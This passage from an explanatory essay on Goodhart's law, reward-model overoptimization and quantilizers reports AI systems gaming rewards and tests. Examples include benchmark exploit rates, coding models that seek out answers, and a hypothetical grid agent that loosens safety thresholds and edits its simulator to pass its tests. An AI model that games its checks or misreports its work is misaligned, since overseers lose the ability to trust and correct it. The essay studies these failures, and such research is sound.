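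Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more generally. They use "strong" only when selection drives true utility to its lowest value, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used it whenever further selection is harmful. The example in the table is therefore strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but only weak by the newer one.

In their strong example, true utility is never negative and averages 1, and low true utility tends to come with large errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the states that score above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes an error of a given size rarer, and in this example rarer errors come with lower true utility. So the heaviness of the tail alone isn't enough to predict the damage.

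Dependence is harmless in Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, where true utility and error jointly follow a bell curve and true utility varies more than the error. Average true utility rises in proportion to the threshold. With variances of 1 and 0.25, it is about 80 per cent of the threshold if the two are independent and about 68 per cent if their covariance is 0.4, because large errors then tend to accompany high true utility and make up more of the score. They call this case *benign* because raising the threshold keeps improving true utility, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected states goes to zero.

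Light tails don't guarantee unlimited gains when the error depends on true utility, even if the proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right except for states between −1 and 1, where it has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to these middling states, because a large error is far more common than an equally large true utility. Kwa and colleagues say that average true utility goes to 0 as the proxy threshold rises, but it goes to 1, because the middling states with true utility near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Either way, the gains stop at a level that many states exceed.

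A subset proxy's error depends on its score in a harmful way. In Neth's example, true utility is happiness plus beauty and the proxy counts only happiness, so the error is minus the amount of beauty. Happiness and beauty compete for resources, so the states with the most happiness tend to have the least beauty, and these are the states the proxy most overrates relative to others.

### Penalties for leaving the base distribution

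Developers who use RLHF usually rely on a Kullback–Leibler penalty rather than selecting everything above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if rewards are heavy-tailed, because in that case, for any target reward and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit.

One such policy raises the probability of responses with rewards above some very high level t to 10/t, which increases the average reward by about 10 or more. Suppose the chance of a reward above x under the base distribution is 1/x³. With t = 1,000, the policy turns a one-in-a-billion event into a one-in-a-hundred event, and the divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it needs to produce a response above t only once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the divergence is about 10 at either level,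 because rewards above the higher level are so much rarer.

In the second case, the policy behaves like the base model 99.999 per cent of the time. If true utility is light-tailed, then as the divergence shrinks to zero, average true utility under such policies approaches a level no higher than the base model's, even though the proxy reward can be as high as you like. But if the error is also light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

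The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these are only one family of high-reward policies. They think training with a fixed penalty strength would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also allow true utility to grow. They worry more about developers holding the divergence near a fixed value. Once most of the reward comes from rare, enormous scores, a policy gains more reward by making those scores even larger than it loses by letting ordinary quality drop.

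They tested this by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a deliberately heavy-tailed proxy. They used an ordinary reward model as true utility and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

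Clipping very high rewards would have prevented this, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. But clipping can introduce its own error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards can get the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Nobody can measure errors directly without knowing true utility, but light-tailed rewards would suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments that language models process) with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

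The smaller model's rewards for random strings roughly followed a bell curve, and so did Starling's rewards for the written texts. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The same proxy can therefore look different under two base distributions. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the written texts, because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

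Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best they found was extremely unlikely under the base model. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so collecting rare, enormous rewards doesn't work with this string. But they could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million. Other experiments have found that optimizing a reward model can lower true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and true utility are dependent, not because of heavy tails.

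El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback loops may produce heavy-tailed errors when a system changes the people who use it. They simulated an algorithm with an adjustable step size that makes recommendations to a user whose tastes drift toward what the user has already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction across random step sizes. Of 100,000 step sizes, the one with the highest proxy score produced a true satisfaction of 986, while the best produced 56,539. The simulation shows that a proxy can correlate fairly well with true satisfaction and still fail severely at its highest scores, but its formula for satisfaction probably exaggerates the effect. A perfect recommendation scores 100,000 in a single round and one that misses the user's taste by 0.1 scores about 100, so a few nearly perfect matches can determine the total.

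Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that the strong form, in which further optimization lowers true utility, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They argue that avoiding it requires the proxy's errors to have a thinner tail than true utility, which is unlikely because a proxy for human preferences leaves so many features unconstrained. They add that developers can't work out the tail in advance because nobody can write down true utility. They conclude that AI development needs a principled limit on optimization.

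The argument about unconstrained features has some force, especially when those features compete with the ones the proxy rewards. But uncertainty about how heavy a tail is doesn't make a heavy one likely. The errors also don't strictly need a thinner tail than true utility, since selection never becomes harmful even when independent bell-shaped errors vary more than true utility does. In addition, the states in Maier and colleagues' argument are trained models, weighted by how likely training is to produce them. If their errors were heavy-tailed but independent, extreme selection would return true utility to that of a typical trained model. Whether that would be a disaster depends on what typical trained models are like, which can't be determined from the tail results.

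## How often does pushing on a proxy lower true value in experiments?

Experimenters can measure how often optimizing a proxy lowers true utility if they choose the true utility themselves. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) come closest to a count in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They computed what agents would do in many small simulated worlds as the agents optimized a proxy harder. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, true reward reached a peak and then fell.

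Some of the worlds were grids with up to 14 squares on a side, some with a cliff that the agent could slip off. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random transitions between them. For each world, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions and set between 10 and 90 per cent of the values to zero. They used the first function as the true reward and mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, which ranged from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it.

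### Why true reward rises and then falls

A robot has an hour to divide between cleaning and cooking, and may leave some of it unused. If it cleans for a fraction x of the hour and cooks for a fraction y, true utility is 2x + 3y, but the proxy is 3x + 2y. The robot starts idle and always changes its plan in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

At first the optimizer adds cleaning and cooking in a ratio of three to two, and true utility rises from 0 to 2.4 by the time the hour is full. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing cooking with cleaning, and each replacement lowers true utility. It ends up cleaning for the whole hour, with a true utility of 2.

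Karwowski and colleagues explain their results with the same geometry in more dimensions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, and expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. An agent that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns and continues along it. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch raises true reward. A later stretch can lower it, but only if that angle exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. For the robot, these angles are about 23 and 11 degrees.

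This explains why a proxy closer to the true reward is less likely to cause a drop, and why drops become more likely as optimization continues, because the path hits more faces at increasingly unfavourable angles.

### What the 19.3 per cent counts

The share of cases with a drop depends on how the experimenters choose the proxies. If we draw all four of the robot's weights independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, true utility falls after its peak half the time, because the proxy favours the wrong task half the time. If the proxy is instead a mixture of the true utility and an unrelated function, in a proportion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, true utility falls only a quarter of the time. The figure of 19.3 per cent also comes from one particular way of sampling worlds and rewards. Nothing suggests that human designers or training processes make errors at the same rates.

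Most of the drops were also small. Karwowski and colleagues set the worst policy's true reward to 0 and the best policy's to 1, and found that drops became roughly exponentially rarer as they got larger. In a separate set of random worlds, the size of the drop had a correlation of 0.29 with the angle between the rewards, so larger angles tended to mean larger drops, but with a lot of variation. At 90 degrees, their fitted line gives an average drop of about 0.03, including cases with no drop. More distant proxies tended to reach their peak earlier. The number of states made no significant difference.

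However, a small drop doesn't imply a small regret. If the robot's true utility is x + 9y and its proxy counts only cleaning, true utility rises from 0 to 1 without any drop, although 9 was attainable. The robot in the first example had a drop of 0.4 and a regret of 1. Value fragility is a claim about regret, so the share of cases with a drop could be higher or lower than the share of ruinous cases.

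### The overoptimization curve

A language model has too many possible responses to search exhaustively for the best one, so researchers plot how quality changes as they optimize harder. Most of this work follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

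They then optimized language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which plays the role of true utility. It rose at first and later fell. To describe the curves, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The formulas that fit best were

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, and the starting model's average score is 0. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at the starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

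Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The formula predicted the new scores well.

Larger proxies did better. In best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, but in reinforcement learning only β did, shrinking as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. A larger language model barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

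They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent, bell-shaped noise alone wouldn't cause it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favour length, but beyond some point extra length stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but the fitted curves don't show which features caused the fall.

The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment measures how a small model fails to copy a larger one and leaves out any difference between the larger model's scores and what people want.

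### Results from newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. The pattern persisted when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels.

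Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues derive this slow growth from a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve. In this model, a response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward equal to the mean. Any expected gain must therefore come from the responses in the data, of which there are at most 2M. The best of 2M such draws is on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

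In this model, searching beyond the data wastes effort but doesn't make the outcome worse than average. The experiment doesn't test this prediction, because the peaks show how much optimization can gain, not how far quality falls afterwards.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that language models trained directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, also get worse at high divergence, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. *RePO* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' formula describes such a method well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score and a different measure replaces the divergence.

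True quality doesn't have to follow this curve, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise then fall, or fall then rise. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduces overoptimization. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

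One of the largest losses comes from a model trained for legal reasoning. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

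In the selection models of the previous section, independent errors couldn't lower average true utility below its starting level. The legal model's decline suggests that the proxy gave worse answers higher scores, unless training did damage in some other way. The decline began early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50 per cent after 15 training steps and 33 per cent after 45, when the logged divergence was still below 0.01. Gao and colleagues had warned that a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

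The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimization as common in modern language models. It adds that too much training can make a model verbose, flattering or rigid even if nobody can measure any reward hacking. A count of measured declines would miss these cases.

### How often do language models exploit the test?

Evaluators can also count how often a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that use software tools. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.8 per cent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Capability alone doesn't explain the differences, since Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5 per cent of tasks without using an exploit.

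A low rate on one benchmark may not carry over to harder work, and the models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested newer coding models and found that nearly all tried to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, but that they rarely did so on easy ones.

These rates are shares of attempts, not of possible errors in values or of optimal states, so they don't measure either "most" claim. A model might exploit 1 per cent of its tasks because its goals are slightly wrong, or because only 1 per cent of the tasks had an exploit it could find. An exploit that earns an undeserved pass on a coding test also does little harm compared with the losses that value fragility predicts.

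### Is a benign record reassuring?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. The three works they cite for this date from 2015 to 2019, so the examples mostly involve systems much weaker than today's. One is a set of test problems in small gridworlds, where the worst an agent can do is get a low score. Published examples also aren't a random sample of failures, because researchers choose which ones to write up.

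Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophe would result from an AI system's competence, so weak systems should be mostly harmless. For example, a coding agent that acted at random while maintaining an energy grid's software would be unlikely to do much harm, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A far more capable agent could get people to accept changes that serve a flawed objective.

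If they are right, we should expect a benign record whether or not value fragility is true, so the record is little evidence against it. The record does count against the simpler view that any error in an objective leads to disaster at any level of ability. It also shows that people can often notice and correct failures while systems are weak. But if the harm is mild at every level of ability anyone has tested, the argument that it becomes catastrophic at higher levels has to rest on theory.

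### Beyond the tested range

Even the largest best-of-N experiments would miss very rare failures. If one response in ten billion is disastrous but gets the top score, a thousand searches with N = 60,000 would probably never find one. So even if true value doesn't fall at any N up to 60,000, it could still fall catastrophically at larger N.

Extrapolating a fitted formula doesn't solve this problem. If the gold score in a best-of-N experiment peaks at N = 100, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that it would return to its starting level at about N = 5 million, then keep falling without limit. The independent heavy-tailed errors of the previous section also produce a peak and a decline, but the decline stops at the starting model's average. The two predictions can look alike over the tested range, so the data may not show whether extreme optimization only loses its gains or leaves the score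 far below where it began. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and more capable models may be able to.

Karwowski and colleagues were able to get close to perfect optimization because their worlds were so small. But a world with a few hundred states can contain few of the rare, disastrous errors that only a very powerful search would find.

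## Can values learned from people stay accurate in the states an optimizer reaches?

Machine learning systems regularly learn concepts that nobody could write down, so perhaps they can learn human values without ruinous errors. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes this argument using human faces. Leaving out the nose ruins a face, much as leaving out boredom ruins the future in Yudkowsky's example. But while a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Grace reports that hardly any of the faces on a face-generating website look obviously misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

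Forgetting to include boredom is the same kind of mistake, and it comes from writing down human values from memory. She guesses that in 2009 this approach seemed closer to the plan than learning values from data.

Grace adds that these errors don't have to be zero. People's values probably differ even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall somewhere within that range, its control of the future should be no worse, in expectation, than control by some other human. She thinks an AI's values could fall further away because its training examples are finite, and because training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values.

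She also finds it hard to describe a value function that is close enough to ours to survive extensive training and yet disastrous. A slightly different concept of justice doesn't sound catastrophic, nor does slightly too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy. With the logarithmic budget, moderately wrong weights lose little value, which supports her view of errors of this kind. The narrow spikes from Cross and colleagues could survive training and still be disastrous, but nobody knows how often training would produce one.

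With language models, the argument extends from faces to values themselves. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person. Writers at MIRI had expected a function that does this to be hard to specify. One of them, Nate Soares, thought the film *Fantasia* gave a fairly realistic picture of the problem. In the film, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks, because GPT-4 generally does what people mean instead of what they literally say. Developers can also ask GPT-4 directly for its judgments and could use the answers as a "human value function", whereas a system that merely understood human values might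 lie about them or stay silent.

### The most face-like image

Critics of the faces argument reply that a face generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer looks for the state with the highest score. The comparable test would be to search for the image that a network rates as most face-like. The critics expect that image to look nothing like a person. If one image in 10,000 is a blob that the network wrongly scores highly, someone who looks at eight random images will almost certainly miss it, but a thorough search for high scores will find it.

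*Adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer, suggest that such blobs are common. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a network that seems to recognize birds may have learned a "squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

Defenders of the argument answer that nobody has to use a network this way. Setting a face generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary face. Some image tools combine a network that has learned what images normally look like with another that scores how well an image matches a request. An agent could similarly consider realistic plans and favour those that score well.

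The critics respond that this works because faces are common in the training images. They predict that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor ones, however strongly someone steered it. If the best futures are very different from the present, an agent that stays close to familiar plans will miss them too.

I think the faces argument is good evidence against one part of Yudkowsky's case, his expectation that an AI's values would lack something as obvious as a nose is on a face. The values could still lack a feature that every training example shares, and consciousness may be one. The argument is only weak evidence about rare errors, because looking at typical outputs is a poor way to find them.

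### Knowing, caring and scoring

People on both sides of this debate often run together three abilities that an AI might have:

- *Representing* human values, which means containing the information needed to predict people's judgments.
- *Being motivated* by them, which means choosing actions on the basis of that information.
- *Scoring novel states correctly under search*, which means that the judgments stay accurate in the states that a search for high scores turns up.

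Barnett's evidence is mostly about representation. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximizing human value, and he agrees that MIRI's writers always expected a capable AI to understand human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might be lying about what it wants, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes naturally, as a person's might. He also acknowledges that smarter systems may be harder to align.

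An AI that represents people's judgments perfectly and sincerely acts on them could still fail if people misjudge the states its search finds. Barnett defines the specification problem as finding a utility function that an AI can safely optimize, but he counts a solution as adequate if it is about as good as human judgment, which is a different standard. An average person may judge everyday outcomes reliably but not futures that a powerful search has selected for their appeal.

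Barnett considers a stricter standard unreasonable. He points to an early essay in which Yudkowsky describes the problem as capturing the judgments that "you would make" and that are already in your brain. Others in the debate take human values to mean what we would conclude after long, idealized reflection. A model that matches the answers people give today could be far from those conclusions, and asking it more questions wouldn't reveal the difference.

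### Reward models outside their training data

Reward models allow a more direct test of how well learned judgments generalize. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the texts that reward models scored in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some alterations pushed their accuracy well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of chat examples.

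Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from new prompts written by people. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from the format, since models now mostly have to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. Scores on the new test were still a good predictor of how useful the reward models were in practice.

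Neither test involves a powerful search or a radically new kind of situation, but the paraphrasing results are still worrying because they show that large errors can lie very close to familiar cases. Wentworth's claim that proxies fail far outside the region where they work therefore needs a broad definition of "far". Training on paraphrases did help, though, which shows that people can repair a known weakness by collecting the right data.

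### Asking people about the states an agent finds

The most useful data for a given agent are judgments of the states that the agent is about to choose. Developers could collect them as follows:

1. Train a proxy on people's judgments of ordinary states.
2. Let the agent search for the state with the highest proxy score, without bringing it about.
3. Ask people to judge that state, and add their judgments to the training data.
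4. Retrain the proxy, and repeat until people agree with its score for the agent's choice.

Sampling again changes how much each response counts toward the typical error. If a reward model's typical error is 0.01, it can be wrong by as much as 1 about a response that makes up one in 10,000 samples. If the developers sample again so that this response makes up half of the data, and the typical error is still 0.01, the model can be wrong about it by at most 0.014.

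The process also needs much less than uniform closeness. Let y be the state the agent finally chooses and x the best state. Suppose people have confirmed that the proxy P overrates y by at most a, and suppose it underrates x by at most b. Then

U(y) ≥ P(y) − a ≥ P(x) − a ≥ U(x) − b − a

The regret is therefore at most a + b, however wrong the proxy is about every other state. Checking the agent's choices keeps a small but doesn't reduce b, because an agent never proposes an excellent state that its proxy badly underrates. Underrating such a state may waste most of the attainable value, but people still end up in a state they have checked.

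In the earlier world of a million states, the best state is worth 0.9, nearly all the others are worthless, and the proxy gives 1,000 of them random scores between 0 and 1. About 100 of these scores are above 0.9. If people repeatedly judge the agent's top choice, about 100 judgments are enough to correct all of those scores, even if each judgment corrects only one state. The agent then almost certainly picks the best state. A hundred judgments of randomly chosen states would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one of the 1,000 errors.

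But with 10²⁰ states and the same error rate, 10¹⁶ states would score too high, so each judgment would have to correct a vast number of similar errors at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* similarly argues that patching reward functions is difficult because there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Retraining also helped only up to a point in the iterated RLHF simulations.

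Marklund and colleagues propose learning preferences *online*, updating the proxy while the agent acts. Designers could give feedback as they watch the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer from its surroundings what the designers want. Their theorems cover only objectives fixed before the agent learns about its environment, so the enormous information requirements don't apply to online learning.

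In the simplified version of their model, a designer needs to list about a million safe outcomes in advance. An agent that already knows its environment could instead propose only attainable outcomes and ask whether each is safe. Since one outcome in a hundred is safe, it would find a safe one after about 100 questions on average. This assumes that the designer answers every question correctly and in time. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avert a catastrophe.

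### Changing the proxy along the way

Updating a proxy can also help when no single proxy covers everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an agent can reach the best state with a series of proxies that each cover only two features, the one where extra resources currently do the most good and the one where they do the least.

Suppose three equally important goods receive 20, 30 and 50 per cent of a budget, and utility is logarithmic. The first proxy includes only the goods at 20 and 50 per cent, and the agent evens them out at 35 per cent each. Extra resources would now add the most utility if spent on the good at 30 per cent, so the next proxy pairs it with one of the others, and both end up at 32.5 per cent. Further rounds bring all three toward a third. No good falls to its minimum, because the agent must keep the omitted good's share constant in each round.

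Neth objects that this method assumes away the reasons for using proxies. Any feature might need to be in the proxy at some stage, so the designer must be able to measure them all. Working out which features currently matter most requires measuring true utility. Holding the ignored features constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them. Using several proxies at once, as some machine learning researchers do, doesn't fully solve the problem, because all of them may miss the same feature.

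Neth then considers a less demanding approach, in which people only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse. If things get worse, they stop the agent and construct a better proxy. This may not reach the best state, but it avoids continuing with a proxy that has clearly failed. It depends on people noticing in time, and Neth warns that the effects of optimization may be delayed. Things may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster or a hostile group.

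In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a failure looks like success for a while. A coding agent manages software for an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall and the tests look fine, so people judging by results would approve until the unprotected grid has a catastrophic blackout.

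If the only way to judge a state were to live in it, the process in the million-state world would pass through about 100 bad states before reaching the best one. If the agent took over the world in the first of them, it might never let anyone correct its proxy again. Judging states before they happen would avoid this, but people would then have to rely on predictions, and the agent may be the one making them.

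### When people misjudge what they see

So far, we have assumed that the people checking the agent's choices make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they have a 1 per cent chance of accepting each worthless state that the proxy rates highly. In the million-state world they have to reject about 100 such states in a row, so the process ends in a worthless state about 63 per cent of the time.

If people's mistakes are independent, asking three people about each state and going with the majority cuts the chance of failure from 63 per cent to about 3 per cent. But if all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 63 per cent. Each round of checking removes errors that people can notice, so the ones they can't notice make up a growing share of those that remain.

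Barnett accepts the argument that alignment should be easier because evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. This is plainly true of many tasks; checking a crossword solution, for example, is easier than finding one. It is less clear when a search has selected the candidates for how good they look, because evaluation then stays reliable only if faking success is at least as hard as achieving it. People are also far better at judging faces than possible futures, and even so, nobody knows what image would most strongly activate a person's own sense of a face, or whether it would look human.

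Developers could try to avoid mistaken judgments by inferring values from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine what people value. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions. Because people make mistakes, we have to infer both. If people were perfectly rational, we would know the planner and could infer the reward from behaviour, though not always a unique one.

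For example, someone says every month that they will save money and then spends it all. They may want to save but have a weak will. They may care more about spending and be acting rationally. Or they may hate spending and always choose the option they like least. Each explanation combines a reward (what the person wants) with a planner (how they choose). All three predict the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what the person would do in every situation couldn't rule any of them out.

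Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the usual remedy, preferring simpler explanations of behaviour, doesn't help. Some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one possible, including that the person is perfectly rational, and that the person is perfectly irrational and has the opposite values. An AI that adopted the second explanation and optimized the inferred values would aim for the worst future instead of the best. This is the minus-sign error again, but here no amount of behavioural data would reveal it.

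"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring people's values from their behavior requires *normative assumptions*, such as which actions count as mistakes, and that these don't follow from observation. In practice people agree on many such assumptions and express them constantly, so a language model trained on human writing probably absorbs a lot of them. The risk is less that a model like GPT-4 will assume people always choose what they hate than that it will get subtler assumptions wrong. RLHF, for instance, treats a person's choice between two answers as evidence of which is better. If people reliably prefer answers that sound confident, the proxy will assign value to confidence, and collecting more comparisons will reinforce the error.

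## Does limiting optimization make an imperfect proxy safe?

If people can't find every error in a proxy, they can still limit how hard an agent optimizes it. As in the spike example, a flawed proxy can work well until the optimizing power gets too high. Cross and colleagues say their results support AI designs that limit optimization pressure, such as the *quantilizer*.

### Choosing at random from the top

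Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of them at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

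Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore end up with a probability above p(a)/q, which means that

expected harm ≤ Σ h(a) p(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Suppose a person has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent.

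If a share b of the base distribution is bad, at most b/q of the top fraction q, as ranked by the proxy, can be bad. With b at one in 1,000, at most a tenth of the actions in the top 1 per cent are bad, so extremal Goodhart must be false there, but it could be true for the top 0.1 per cent. The bound doesn't depend on the proxy, so it holds for every possible error in values, even one that reverses the sign of the whole function. It therefore requires no measure over errors, but the designer must explicitly choose a measure over actions.

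The next table shows a quantilizer applied to the spike example, with a uniform base distribution. The faulty stretch, where true utility is almost zero, covers 0.1 per cent of all states.

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of it in the faulty stretch | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 0.01 |

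Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. It returns one of N draws, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. A Kullback–Leibler penalty does not cap this increase, which is why it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

According to MIRI, quantilizing also achieves the highest expected proxy score of any strategy that limits harm in this way. All the harm might come from a single action, so a strategy that guarantees the bound for every possible pattern of harm must give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q. Under those caps, the best strategy is to give the highest-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

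### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. A common objection to agents that settle for a good-enough result is that they might get it by building a maximizer. A quantilizer avoids this only if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. If one person in 1,000 would delegate the task to a powerful maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so 10 per cent of the time. Designers would probably have to learn the base distribution from examples of human behaviour, and errors in that model could also make the quantilizer less safe. If the model gives disasters a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the upper limit on the quantilizer's probability of disaster rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

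The bound also assumes that benefits can't offset harms. Suppose half of the base actions do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, so the net harm is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a bad proxy could keep only the harmful half. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A risk of one in 10,000 per decision adds up to 63 per cent over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1 per cent for the person in the example. The problem is worse when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent takes a certain risk ten times in a row. A person who takes that risk 1 per cent of the time has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of causing the disaster. But a quantilizer that makes each decision separately with q = 0.01, and whose proxy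 scores the risk highest, takes it every time.

Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans would fix this by capping the chance of disaster at 10⁻¹⁸. However, it would also limit the agent to making a successful plan at most 100 times as likely overall, instead of up to 100 times as likely at each step.

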